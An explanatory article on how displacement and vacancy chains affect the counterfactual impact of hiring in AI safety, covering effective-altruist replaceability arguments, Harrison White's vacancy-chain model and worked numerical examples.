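# Displacement and vacancy chains in AI safety hiring

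## What changes when one person takes an AI safety job instead of another?

Displacement chains and vacancy chains are the job moves that follow when an employer hires one person instead of another. In a displacement chain, the runner-up takes another job, which someone else might otherwise have had. In a vacancy chain, the new hire's old job opens up, and someone may leave another job to fill it. Anyone estimating how much good a hire does has to decide how to account for these moves. Most of the discussion has taken place within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good. The question also comes up in AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, where many people choose their jobs with the same aim.

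Suppose a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities has one opening for a research engineer. It hires Ruth, who leaves a job in a university safety group. Daniel, who is about to finish a training fellowship and has no job lined up, is the runner-up, meaning the nonprofit would have hired him if Ruth had not been available. Suppose also, unrealistically, that we could count useful results, and that Ruth produces ten in her first year. Those ten are her direct impact, the good she visibly does in the job, ignoring what would have happened without her.

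Ruth's old and new employers belong to two of the four main kinds of AI safety organization. AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams. Nonprofits such as METR work outside the companies to study and test models. Governments run institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Universities have research groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. With their skills, Ruth and Daniel could plausibly work at any of the four.

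### Counting what would have happened anyway

Ruth's net effect is the difference between the world in which she takes the job and the world in which she doesn't, counting everyone whose job changes. This comparison is counterfactual because only one of the two worlds happens, and the other has to be estimated.

The usual illustration is a surgeon. It appears in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, a 2015 post from a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. A surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations, so she seems to have saved 100 lives. But if she had turned the job down, someone else would probably have taken it and operated on the same patients. Her true impact is therefore smaller than the good she does directly. The name for this consideration is replaceability. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion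 site, defines it as the degree to which the impact of a role would vary if the next most likely candidate held it. (Read literally, that has the scale upside down: the less the impact would vary, the more replaceable the person is.)

An earlier blog post, *Replaceability* (2012), estimates how many lives a surgeon saves. If she performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from age 25 to 70, she saves about 4,000 people. If she retires at 47, her colleagues work extra hours until the hospital finds a replacement, and other surgeons save the 2,000 people she would have saved. By becoming a surgeon, she therefore adds only the difference between the number of people she saves and the number her replacement would have saved. If the replacement would save 4,000 people, a surgeon who saves 4,400 adds 400, and one who saves 3,600 reduces the total by 400.

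The same reasoning requires a guess about Daniel in Ruth's case. If he would have produced nine results in the nonprofit's job, Ruth's ten results amount to a gain of only one. This estimate is a single comparison, meaning that it subtracts only what the runner-up would have done in the same job and ignores all later moves. The best-known academic treatment, MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), uses the same proportions. MacAskill imagines Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week where her replacement would save nine, and credits her with one.

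William MacAskill, a philosopher, argues that a graduate typically does more good by earning a high salary and giving much of it away than by working for a charity. His estimate depends heavily on how much good a replacement would do in the charity job. He guesses that a typical donor could fund two charity workers, at charities ten times as cost-effective, and that half of the benefit from the donor's own charity work would have come about anyway. Multiplying two by ten, and by two again because only half of that benefit is additional, gives a factor of forty in favor of donating. With Sophie's figures, nine tenths of the benefit would have come about anyway, which raises the factor to two hundred. Neither figure includes what the replacement would have done in another job. MacAskill admits in a footnote that replacement can be "considerably more complex" than he describes, depending on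 the facts. He omits the detail because his basic philosophical point does not need it, but it matters to a person choosing between two actual jobs.

### MacAskill's three levels

Effective altruists noticed fairly early that they were using one word for arguments of very different quality. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) credits MacAskill with a set of labels for them: the "simple view", "simplistic replaceability" and "correct replaceability". The post defines only correct replaceability, which takes in the full set of counterfactual outcomes, in the job itself and in every other job that the decision affects. The other two labels fit the estimates already made for Ruth, so the natural reading is this:

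- On the simple view, Ruth's hire is worth ten results, because that is what she produces.
- On simplistic replaceability it is worth one, because Daniel would have produced nine.
- On correct replaceability the figure is still open, because it depends on what Daniel does now, on what happens to the job Ruth left, and on what other people do in response.

The people who popularized the single comparison knew that it left something out. Benjamin Todd, one of the founders of 80,000 Hours, dealt with the wider view in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd 2012), a year before MacAskill's paper came out. According to an AI-generated abstract of the thesis, whose wording deserves some caution, Todd called the single comparison the "Simple Analysis" and objected that it ignores an "Iteration Effect", the whole chain of replacements that takes place. His "Sophisticated Analysis"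 considers each step of that chain.

### Two sequences from one hire

One thing it leaves out is what Daniel does after the nonprofit turns him down. He might take a job at a government institute that would otherwise have gone to Farah, who then has to look elsewhere. This is a displacement chain, the sequence of moves that starts when a runner-up loses out on one job and takes another, which may displace someone else.

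Ruth's old job at the university is now open. Her old group may hire Owen from a company's safety team, which would leave the company with a job to fill. This is a vacancy chain, a sequence of moves in which filling one job opens another, and sociologists have a formal model of it. The surgeon's early retirement starts one too. The blog post follows it only as far as the hospital's new surgeon, but unless that surgeon was out of work, another hospital now has a vacancy.

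A displacement chain follows people looking for jobs, while a vacancy chain follows openings that need to be filled. The two can meet. Suppose the university group hires Daniel to replace Ruth, who produced six useful results a year there, and Daniel produces four. With Ruth's move, the two organizations together get her ten results at the nonprofit plus Daniel's four at the university, or fourteen. Without it, Daniel would have produced nine at the nonprofit and Ruth six at the university, or fifteen. Hiring Ruth therefore loses one result a year overall, although comparing the two candidates only at the nonprofit showed a gain of one. If Daniel were unusually good at university research and produced eight results there, hiring Ruth would be a gain of three. Comparing Ruth with Daniel at the nonprofit can't distinguish these cases, because their results there are the same in both.

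The example is simple because Daniel had no job. If he had been employed, hiring him would also have opened a vacancy, and measuring the effect of Ruth's move would require comparing her vacancy chain with the one his hiring would have started.

It helps to pull the two sequences apart by holding one side of the market still.

| | A person added to a fixed set of jobs | A job added to a fixed set of people |
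|---|---|---|
| Ruth's case, altered to fit | Ruth arrives from outside AI safety and takes a post that Daniel would have had | The nonprofit creates a new post, and Ruth leaves the university for it |
| What follows | A displacement chain | A vacancy chain |
| What is left over at the end | A person with no job in the field | A job that nobody fills |
| What to ask next | What does that person do instead? | What work goes undone? |

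Ruth's actual hire has features of both columns, since she takes one job and leaves another. In a real market, the number of jobs and the number of applicants can also change. An employer may stretch its budget to hire two good applicants, and a vacancy may attract someone who had never considered the field.

In 2014, 80,000 Hours used standard economics to consider how many extra jobs of a given type are created, on average, when one more person joins the pool of workers for that type of job. In the textbook model, the newcomer pushes wages down very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers leave for better pay elsewhere. The number of extra jobs is between zero and one, depending on whether employers or workers respond more strongly, and it is one half if they respond equally. This is an expected value, since a single worker will rarely cause any visible change.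 For example, if a newcomer lowers the wage from $15.01 to $15.00, and there is an even chance that this is just enough for some employer to hire one more person, the expected gain is half a job.

The post's tentative estimates vary widely between fields. Where a regulator or a profession caps the number of places, as with medical training in the UK, a newcomer adds close to zero. The estimates for banking and consultancy are below one half, because people there can easily move to other industries. The figure for charity work may be between one half and one, since people who strongly want to do it don't leave when pay dips. For a very specialized employer such as GiveWell, which evaluates charities and had said openly that it struggled to find suitable staff, the estimate is close to one, though the post abandons the supply-and-demand model for this case.

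These judgments come from a model, not measurements, and they don't fit Ruth's case well. A nonprofit with a grant for one engineer will not hire a second because engineers have become a cent cheaper. The model also assumes that workers are about equally skilled, so it ignores the difference between Ruth's ten results and Daniel's nine. The single comparison between Ruth and Daniel counts that difference but assumes that the number of jobs stays the same.

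Some employers may not displace anyone. *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, a critical blog post, describes "threshold hiring", in which a firm takes every applicant who is good enough. Its example is the trading firm Jane Street, which by its account was growing as fast as it could find able people, so accepting one person didn't keep anyone else out. If Ruth's nonprofit works like this and Daniel clears the bar, it hires them both and no displacement chain starts, though the university still has a vacancy. A commenter named Paul replied that something must determine the threshold. Firms probably raise it as their sector gets more crowded and lower it as people leave, so over time a newcomer does push out someone, though no one can identify whom. That seems right for an industry with diminishing returns, but it is less clear for a nonprofit limited by grants and managers' time. For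 any particular hire, it helps to find out whether the employer would have made a second offer.

### The correction of 2015

By 2015, 80,000 Hours had stopped endorsing the single comparison because Todd had seen people misuse replaceability in two ways. Some took jobs they thought might be harmful, reasoning that someone else would do the same harm, and others avoided high-impact nonprofits, reasoning that someone else would do the same good. Both groups concluded that their impact was negligible, but the argument shows only that it is smaller than it looks. For example, if Ruth's true impact is half of her ten results, she still adds five.

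He gave three reasons for doubting that the reduction is usually large. An employer that loses its first choice may find nobody else at the same salary, in which case the first choice is not replaceable. The top candidate may be much better than the next one, as organizations that find hiring hard often report. And the person who would otherwise have taken the job can work for another socially valuable organization, which creates "complicated ripple effects".

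The first two reasons only improve the single comparison, by correcting the guess about what would have happened in the same job. Neither comes with a measurement, and 80,000 Hours' evidence on hiring is hard to apply to them. In a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd describes surveys in which organizations valued keeping their most recent hire at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. As he points out, the organizations had already paid to select and train those people, so the figures combine the employee's ability with the cost of starting again. The high figures therefore don't show that runners-up were far behind, or how far Daniel was behind Ruth when the nonprofit chose.

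The ripple effects are a different kind of reason because they occur outside the job. A comparison of the two candidates alone leaves these effects out, so it would be wrong even with better information about both people. The 2015 post mentions ripple effects but does not elaborate on them.

In a 2015 post, 80,000 Hours conceded that in its early days it sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view, in which people could just compare themselves with whoever would otherwise have taken the job, and their direct impact was typically near zero. It had also used this view as a partial defense of potentially harmful jobs. This is a larger admission than Todd made in a comment under *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, where he wrote that 80,000 Hours had never told people their net direct impact in a harmful career was zero. According to the 2015 post, people were mistakenly counting only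 their tangible impact, but the full consequences of accounting for counterfactuals were hard to spell out, and the short version was sometimes more misleading than the mistake it replaced. Todd apologized, and worried that the idea had put some people off jobs at high-impact organizations, including 80,000 Hours.

He still thought that direct and counterfactual impact differ, and that career advice which looks only at direct impact is shallow. He recommended either researching the particular case, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, or relying on things that are easier to judge, such as personal fit and whether the organization does important work. Ruth could ask the nonprofit and learn that it would have hired Daniel, but she still wouldn't know where Daniel will go or who, if anyone, will fill her job at the university. Those later moves may have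 no net effect, or they may matter more than the one result that separates her from Daniel.

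## What is a vacancy chain, and how long do real ones run?

If Owen takes Ruth's old job at the university, the opening moves to the company he leaves. If the company then hires someone from a government institute, the opening moves to the institute. The opening moves in the opposite direction from the people. Research on careers usually follows people from job to job, but the sociologist Harrison White followed vacancies and built a theory of job mobility on their movement in *Chains of Opportunity* (1970).

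He studied the records of American Methodist, Presbyterian and Episcopal clergy. A vacancy appeared when a pastor died, retired or changed careers, or when a new church opened. If the church hired a pastor from another church, that church then had a vacancy to fill. The chain ended when a church hired someone who wasn't leaving another church, or when a post stayed empty.

In White's scheme, even a very talented minister has to wait until a better church has an opening, which depends on deaths, retirements and moves elsewhere in the denomination. Each move also makes the next one possible, so the moves aren't independent. A study of individual ministers might instead attribute a promotion to talent or education.

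Each church has one pastor, so it is clear who succeeded whom. Blum, Roth and Rothblum (1997) explain in *Vacancy Chains and Equilibration in Senior-Level Labor Markets* that sociologists have concentrated on employers with exactly one senior worker for this reason. White found that a retirement at a large church started a longer chain than a vacancy at a small one. Large churches often hired from other large or medium-sized churches, while small churches often promoted an assistant pastor, whose promotion left no other church without a pastor. In college football, the longest chains of head coaches also start at the most prestigious teams, which tend to hire head coaches from other teams.

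### What has to be true of the jobs

In June 1986 the sociologist Ivan Chase dropped an empty snail shell into a tide pool on Long Island. A small hermit crab moved into it and left its old shell behind. A second crab took that shell, and about ten minutes later a third crab took the second crab's old shell, abandoning a small shell with a large hole in it. Chase and his students started more of these vacancy chains over two summers. On average, 2.5 crabs per chain got a new shell, and large shells started longer chains than small ones.

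Chase tells the story in Scientific American's *Hermit Crabs Trade Up by Exchanging Shells in Queue*, where he credits White with working out what a resource must be like to move in chains. Applied to jobs, the conditions are roughly these:

- People want the jobs, and few are free.
- Only one person can hold a job at a time.
- Nobody can take a job until it is vacant.
- The job still exists after its holder leaves.
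- Most of the people who move already have a job to leave behind.

Shells and houses have all of these properties, but a pay rise doesn't, because the person who gets one leaves nothing behind for anyone else. A chain stops when the last condition isn't met, as when a new hire who didn't already have a job, such as Daniel, leaves no vacancy behind.

### The average length of a chain

White's model turns this into arithmetic. Let p be the probability that an employer fills a vacancy with someone who already has a job in the system, such as a pastor from another church. In that case there is another vacancy to fill. With probability 1 − p the chain stops, because a newcomer takes the job or nobody does. Suppose p is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier. The sequence is then a Markov process, meaning that what happens next depends only on the present state. Counting the first vacancy,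 the average length L is:

L = 1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

The 1 stands for the first vacancy, which certainly exists. A second exists with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. If p is 0.6, the average chain has 2.5 vacancies.

Chain lengths vary widely around that average. When p is 0.6, 40% of chains stop at the first vacancy, 24% have exactly two, and 22% have four or more. The average rises faster as p increases, reaching 5 when p is 0.8 and 10 when p is 0.9, so where chains are long, a small error in p changes the average a lot.

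The value of p is the share of vacated jobs that employers refill, multiplied by the share of those hires who come from inside the system. If employers refill nine out of ten jobs and take two thirds of their hires from one another, p is 0.6.

A chain's measured length, such as 2.5, therefore depends on where the researcher draws the boundary of the system. If the university replaces Ruth with a software engineer from a bank, the chain ends as far as AI safety is concerned, but the bank has a vacancy and may start hiring.

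### When jobs have different ranks

A single p can't explain why large churches start longer chains than small ones. White's model deals with this by sorting jobs into ranks and replacing p with a table of probabilities, Q. The entry q_ij is the probability that an employer with a vacancy at rank i hires someone from a job at rank j, which opens a vacancy at rank j. The entries in row i add up to the probability that the chain continues, and whatever is missing from 1 is the probability that it ends there. The formula for the average length becomes:

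N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it counts the first vacancy. Q gives the chances for the second vacancy and Q² for the third. The −1 means a matrix inverse, which does the job of dividing by 1 − p. In the resulting table N, the entry n_ij is the average number of vacancies at rank j in a chain that starts at rank i. The average length of a chain that starts at rank i, L_i, is the sum of row i. It can also be written as one vacancy plus the average length of whatever follows:

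L_i = 1 + q_i1 L_1 + q_i2 L_2 + …

In *What Are Jobs Worth?*, Persky, Felsenstein and Carlson (2004) applied this method to the American labor market to find out how much good a state does when it subsidizes new jobs. They couldn't trace real chains because surveys record the jobs a worker has held, but almost none record the workers who have held a particular job. Instead, they used job changes from 1987 to 1993 in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows the same people over time. They sorted jobs into five wage groups and calculated where the people who took jobs in each group had come from.

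The calculation starts with the lowest wage group, number 5. Of the people who took these jobs, 34.5% left another job in the same group, so the average chain length is 1/(1 − 0.345), or 1.53. Of the people who took group 4 jobs, 47.3% left another job in group 4 and 13.3% left one in group 5. The average length for group 4, L_4, is therefore 1 + 0.473 L_4 + 0.133 × 1.53, which gives 2.28. The remaining groups follow the same way, one at a time.

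| Wage group of the new job | Hires who left a job in the region | Hires who had been unemployed or out of the labor force | Hires who moved in from outside | Average number of vacancies | Benefit per dollar of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 73.1% | 6.9% | 20.1% | 3.48 | $0.43 |
| 2 | 76.8% | 7.6% | 15.6% | 3.48 | $0.42 |
| 3 | 67.5% | 17.2% | 15.4% | 2.73 | $0.56 |
| 4 | 60.6% | 29.3% | 10.0% | 2.28 | $0.62 |
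| 5 (lowest) | 34.5% | 55.2% | 10.2% | 1.53 | $0.69 |

If every vacancy in a chain were as likely as the first to end it, a new job in group 2 would start a chain of 4.3 vacancies. The estimate is lower, at 3.48, because later vacancies tend to be in lower-paid groups, where employers more often hire people without jobs.

These chains are simulated, and the simulation assumes that only the wage group of the current vacancy matters. It therefore treats a mid-level job that opens because its holder moved to the top group the same as a mid-level job that the state has just created. It also cannot account for people who move to a lower wage group. The chains stop at the edge of the region, but a fifth of the people who took the best-paid jobs came from outside it, and any who left jobs there started further moves that these figures omit.

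### A longer chain is not a better one

The last column of the table gives estimates of how much workers gain from a new job. The gains are smallest where the chains are longest, and they average about 50 cents for each dollar of wages the new job pays.

An invented example shows where the other 50 cents go. A new job pays $100 a day. It goes to someone who earned $80, whose old job goes to someone who earned $60, whose old job goes to someone without a job who could otherwise have got by on the equivalent of $40. Each of the three gains $20, for a total of $60, which equals the first wage minus the value of the last person's alternative ($100 − $40). The wages in between cancel out, so a longer chain would produce the same total if it also ended with someone whose alternative was worth $40. In the real data, the last person to join a high-wage chain often comes from outside the region and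 probably had good alternatives.

*Problem with Impact Analysis*, a chapter in Persky, Felsenstein and Carlson's book on job chains (2004), contrasts this method with two common ones. Some studies count all the wages from a new job as a benefit. Others subtract the lowest wage the worker would have accepted, which one estimate puts at 90% of the actual wage, and so find almost no benefit. Effective altruists made similar estimates when they credited Sophie with all ten of the lives she saved, or with only one. In both cases, the larger figure leaves out alternatives, and the smaller one includes only one person's alternative.

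Some vacancy chains do harm. Chase also describes research on drug syndicates, which found that when the police arrest a high-ranking dealer, the arrest creates a long chain in which many people in the organization move up.

### Chains that researchers have traced

After White's work on the clergy, other researchers studied state police and military officers. According to Scientific American, White and these later researchers typically found that about 2.5 to 3.5 people moved in each chain. In the simple formula, that range corresponds to a p between 0.6 and 0.71. (The number of people who move equals the number of vacancies if a newcomer fills the last one, and is one lower if nobody does.)

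Homes are easier to trace than jobs because every home has an address. In the 1960s Frank Kristof, a New York City housing official, found that each newly built apartment allowed about 2.4 families to move somewhere better. A later national study found an average of 3.5 families.

Chase finds it striking that crabs and people both average about three moves per chain, and he guesses that birth and death rates might be part of the reason. The similarity may need less explanation than he thinks, because quite different markets can produce similar averages. If p is the chance that a chain continues at each step, any p between 0.5 and 0.71 gives an average between 2 and 3.5.

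In the largest of these tracing exercises, *The effect of new market-rate housing construction on the low-income housing market*, Mast (2023) identified 52,000 residents of new apartment buildings in large American cities. He looked up their previous addresses, found out who lives there now, looked up where those people had lived before, and continued for six rounds. By the sixth round, nearly 40% of the homes were in neighborhoods with below-median incomes, although the new buildings are typically expensive. Some chains ended in each round, and he didn't follow any past the sixth, so the six rounds don't show how long the average chain is.

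The later moves also take time. In his slides for *New Market-Rate Housing and Housing Affordability*, Mast (2019) assumes one to three months per round, so the sixth round would end six to eighteen months after the start. Hiring may well be slower, since an employer has to advertise, interview and wait for the new person to work out a notice period. If Ruth's university takes half a year to replace her, half a year of her old work goes undone, even if her successor is just as good.

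### How often employers refill a job

*Jobs and Matches* (Schoefer and Mercan, 2019) uses an annual survey of 7,500 to 15,000 German workplaces from 2000 to 2015, in which employers gave the reason for the last opening they had filled. In 56% of cases, they were replacing someone who had left, either permanently or temporarily, for example on maternity leave. About 35% of the openings were for new permanent jobs, and about 8% were to meet a temporary rise in demand. The survey doesn't separate resignations from dismissals with certainty, though the examples it gives employers suggest resignations. The paper used these data to test economists' long-standing assumption that a job is a match between one worker and one firm and disappears when the worker leaves, which would rule out vacancy chains.

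The 56% figure shows where openings come from, but p is the probability that an employer refills a job. To measure refilling, Schoefer and Mercan used a second survey, which followed West German workplaces with at least 50 employees from 1993 to 2008. In those workplaces, each additional resignation was associated with 0.74 to 1.0 additional hires, almost all in the same year.

They also guess that replacements make up about 93% of openings in the United States, where people change jobs far more often. They assume that both countries create new jobs at the same rate, which they admit may be extreme. In *Vacancy Chains*, Elsby, Michaels and colleagues (2022) used records from American employers and found that about 45% of hires are replacements. Openings and hires aren't quite the same, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap, and the estimate from American records deserves more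 weight.

Elsby and colleagues explain replacement hiring by the investment needed to set up a position. A firm has to buy equipment and work out who does which tasks. Most of that remains useful after the employee quits, so a firm may refill a job that it would not create from scratch. In their model, highly productive firms start chains by creating positions. A chain continues when the new hire leaves a firm that wants to keep its staff at the same size, and ends when the hire comes from unemployment or from a firm willing to shrink. Each new position leads to about two hires on average, and chains get shorter in recessions.

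That average is slightly below what sociologists found for clergy and coaches. It comes from a model that Elsby and colleagues fitted to the data. To make the model fit, they need a cost of creating a position that is as much as thirty times the usual estimates of hiring costs. They may have left out another reason why firms keep their staff numbers steady.

A more basic objection to counting the end of a chain as a gain comes from the economist Robert Hall, whom Schoefer and Mercan quote. He criticized an earlier account of vacancy chains for stopping when an unemployed person gets a job. If the unemployment rate is constant, he argued, someone else must be losing a job at the same time, so the chain doesn't end there. Schoefer and Mercan reply that replacement hiring can raise total employment, as long as employers don't create correspondingly fewer new jobs. They reviewed 15 studies and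 concluded that this crowding out is very limited in the short run. Experiments on job-search programs cover the opposite case, in which more people compete for the same jobs.

Hall's objection has a counterpart in AI safety. Suppose Ruth's move eventually allows a newcomer to join a government institute, but a funder with a fixed budget for the whole field pays for the nonprofit's new post by cutting one elsewhere. The chain ends with a newcomer getting a job, but the field is no larger than before.

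### How a market settles down after a vacancy

White's model contains probabilities but no individuals, so it can't explain why the university would choose Owen. Blum and colleagues ask where the randomness in these models comes from. Some of it reflects preferences that a researcher can't observe, such as Owen's wish to work at a university. Some might be luck, such as which employer calls first. They show that this kind of luck doesn't affect the outcome in their model.

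In one model of vacancy chains, workers and jobs start in a stable matching: no one would rather be unmatched, and no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their current matches. Then someone retires, or an employer creates a job. The employer with the vacancy makes an offer to the worker it likes best. If she prefers the new job, she takes it, and her old employer starts looking. If she refuses, the employer tries the next person on its list. Workers only move to jobs they prefer, and no employer asks the same person twice, so the offers eventually stop.

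At that point the matching is stable again. Given everyone's preferences and starting positions, the result doesn't depend on the order in which employers act, or on whether they fill each vacancy immediately or wait until several have built up.

Suppose the nonprofit and a company both have openings and both want Ruth, who likes the nonprofit best. She ends up at the nonprofit whichever calls first. If the nonprofit does, she accepts and later turns the company down. If the company does, she accepts its offer but drops it when the nonprofit calls, and the company has to look for someone else.

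The result depends on Ruth being willing to change her mind. If she starts at the company in March, she may feel unable to leave when the nonprofit calls in April. If she stays, the nonprofit hires Daniel, and the timing of the offers has decided where both of them work. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that the order of offers matters if the process stops early. That probably happens often in a small field where people know each other and stay in a job for a year or more.

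They also find that after a retirement or a new job, none of the remaining workers is worse off than before, and none of the original employers is better off. The reverse holds when workers arrive or jobs disappear, so a new arrival, which starts a displacement chain, can't make any employer worse off or any existing worker better off.

"Better off" here refers only to what workers and employers want. In the original example, Ruth at the nonprofit and Daniel at the university produce fourteen results together, and they would produce fifteen if they swapped jobs. If Ruth and the nonprofit prefer each other, the market will still match them, and the total will be fourteen.

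The length of a chain also depends on preferences. Chains aren't always shorter when people already have jobs they like, even though fewer of them might be expected to want to move. Ando and Kitahara (2026) show this in *Vacancy chain length in a matching model*, using a model where employers can't dismiss anyone. Comparing two arrangements of workers across jobs, they find that chains in the one workers prefer are the same length or shorter if no employer ranks an outsider above any of the people it has gained in that arrangement.

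### Do AI safety jobs work like this?

Some AI safety jobs are much like the church posts White studied. If a government institute has a fixed number of research posts, it can't give one to a new person until the current holder leaves. It will probably want a successor who does similar work, so its vacancies should pass from employer to employer.

Other jobs exist because of the person who does them. A university may have created Ruth's position because it liked her research idea, and when she leaves it might spend the money on something else. An independent researcher with a personal grant leaves no job to fill. Jobs like these can shorten chains. If employers refill only half of their jobs instead of nine tenths, and still take two thirds of their hires from one another, p falls from 0.6 to 0.33 and the average chain length falls from 2.5 to 1.5.

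Specialized work causes a different problem. Wage groups work reasonably well for the American economy, where thousands of people could do a typical job. But if only five people could continue Ruth's research, the university's options depend on what those five are doing this year. It might wait for one of them, or fill the position with someone good who works on another topic, which would end the research. Sorting jobs by specialty as well as rank would describe such cases better, but a small field has too few job moves to estimate all the probabilities.

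With so few jobs, even a correct average is a poor guide to any particular case. At p = 0.6, the most likely length for the chain Ruth's departure starts is one vacancy. Someone who wants to know what will happen to her old job would learn more by asking the university whether it plans to replace her, and whom it has in mind.

Some AI safety employers also hire without waiting for a vacancy. Under threshold hiring, which Jane Street reportedly practiced, an employer takes any candidate who is good enough, so a departure doesn't create a new opening.

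Finally, p depends on how often AI safety employers hire from one another, which German or American averages don't measure. A growing field has to bring in people from outside, and the chain within the field ends when a newcomer takes a job. If the university replaces Ruth with Daniel, who has just finished a fellowship, Ruth's vacancy is the only one in the chain.

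## How are the effects on displaced candidates added up?

The length of a chain shows how many people move, but not how much good the moves do. Working that out requires comparing, for every job that changes hands, the person who has it now with the person who would otherwise have had it.

Effective altruists have written these comparisons as a single sum. Suppose Daniel displaces Farah at the government institute, as before, and Farah takes a job at a think tank that would have gone to a fourth researcher, Mei. If each name stands for the results that person would produce in the job, then:

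net effect = (Ruth − Daniel) at the nonprofit + (Daniel − Farah) at the institute + (Farah − Mei) at the think tank + …

The single comparison is only the first bracket. The sum continues as long as people keep displacing one another. If Mei gives up on AI safety, the sum stops after three brackets. If she takes a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the sum gains one more term, everything she produces there, because there is no one else's output to subtract.

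To keep the first calculation simple, let Ruth come from outside AI safety, so that she leaves no vacancy in the field.

### A worked example

In this model, a person's results equal their ability multiplied by the value of their job. Ruth's ability is 1.0, Daniel's 0.9, Farah's 0.8 and Mei's 0.7. The nonprofit's job is worth 10, the institute's 6 and the think tank's 3. Ruth therefore produces ten results at the nonprofit, where Daniel would have produced nine, as in the original example.

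| Job | Value | Without Ruth | With Ruth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 10 | Daniel, 9.0 | Ruth, 10.0 | +1.0 |
| Government institute | 6 | Farah, 4.8 | Daniel, 5.4 | +0.6 |
| Think tank | 3 | Mei, 2.1 | Farah, 2.4 | +0.3 |
| Total | | 15.9 | 17.8 | +1.9 |

Ruth's direct impact is 10, the single comparison gives 1, and the full chain gives 1.9 if Mei drops out. Every bracket is positive because every job goes to someone slightly better than before. The later brackets are smaller because those jobs are worth less.

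With Ruth and her job unchanged, what Daniel does affects the total more than these small improvements do. If he leaves AI safety at once, Farah and Mei keep their jobs and the net effect is 1, so the single comparison is exactly right. But he might take an added position, meaning one that exists or is filled only because he was available. An added position worth 5 contributes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which brings the total to 5.5. If it were worth 10, Ruth's net effect would be 10, the same as her direct impact.

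An estimate of Ruth's impact can easily include too much of Daniel's later work. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* describes a choice between Amy and Bob, who is almost as good. If Amy gets the job, Bob takes another high-impact job in the community, and the article counts this as significant extra impact. That is true if Bob's other job would have stayed empty, but if someone else would have filled it, the extra impact depends on who that was. In Ruth's case, the institute gains only 0.6 results from hiring Daniel, because he produces 5.4 and Farah would have produced 4.8. Adding all 5.4 to the single comparison gives 6.4, more than three times the correct total.

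Todd has suggested a shorter formula, which takes what a person produces, subtracts what someone else would have produced in the same position, and adds the value of any resources this frees up. Here the freed resource is Daniel's time, which is worth 0.9 if he goes to the institute and 4.5 if he takes the added position worth 5. The formula is correct, but you have to follow the chain to find the value of the freed resource.

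### When the middle of the chain cancels

The same total can be broken down by person. Ruth contributes 10 results. Daniel produces 3.6 fewer than he would have at the nonprofit, Farah produces 2.4 fewer than at the institute, and Mei loses all of her 2.1. These losses add up to 8.1, which offsets most of Ruth's 10 results and leaves a net gain of 1.9.

If all four have an ability of 1.0, Ruth adds 10, Daniel loses 4, Farah loses 3 and Mei loses 3, for a total of zero. Adding up by job gives the same answer at once, since each job produces the same results whoever has it. If Mei finds an added position worth 5, she gains 2 instead of losing 3, and the total is 5. When candidates are equally able, the moves in the middle cancel out, as the wages in the middle of a job chain did. The net effect is the work the last person does in the field that would not have been done otherwise.

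*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a 2021 post on the EA Forum, describes a hiring chain in which the candidates differ in skill. A software developer joins Charity A. The runner-up goes to Charity B, which would have hired someone less skilled, and that person goes to Charity C in place of someone who wasn't really qualified. The post concludes that one hire can improve several organizations. A commenter points out that the hire makes no difference if someone else would have done the job equally well, but does if the job would have stayed empty.

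Both are right, but the empty job can be anywhere in the chain. In the post's example, a machine-learning expert who is willing to work in government takes a job that had several other good applicants, which frees one of them for a job that nobody would otherwise have done.

When candidates differ only slightly, most of the total still comes from the end of the chain. With the original abilities, an added position worth 5 brings the net effect to 5.5 if Daniel takes it straight away and 5.4 if Mei takes it after everyone else has moved, so which of them takes it makes little difference.

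AI safety may have many such close candidates. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports, based on its author's unpublished research, that many of the field's research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The post puts the number of fellows graduating in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. With that many people looking for similar work, a runner-up could easily be as good as the person hired. But a low acceptance rate doesn't show how good the rejected applicants were, and an employer may want skills that few fellows have.

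### Subtracting what Ruth would have done otherwise

The figure of 1.9 compares Ruth's job with a world in which she does nothing. Her real alternative is probably another job, which has its own displacement chain. If she took the institute's job instead, Daniel would stay at the nonprofit, Farah would go to the think tank and Mei would drop out.

| Job Ruth takes | Direct impact | Single comparison | Full chain |
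|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 10 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Government institute | 6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Think tank | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

By the single comparison, Ruth should go to the institute, because Farah is further behind her than Daniel is. By the full chain, she should go to the nonprofit. Mei drops out and Farah ends up at the think tank either way, so Ruth's choice only affects which of the top two jobs she and Daniel each get. Ruth is better than Daniel by 0.1 and the nonprofit's job is worth 4 more than the institute's, so the nonprofit is ahead by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Direct impact also puts the nonprofit ahead, but by 4, which is ten times too much.

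In the original story, Ruth already produced six results a year at a university job. If the university doesn't replace her, those six are lost, and the net effect of her move is 1.9 − 6 = −4.1. If it hires Mei after the think tank turns her down, Mei produces 4.2 results there and the net effect is 0.1. If it hires Daniel instead, both Farah and Mei keep their jobs. Ruth produces four more results than before and Daniel produces 3.6 fewer than he would have at the nonprofit, so the net effect is 0.4.

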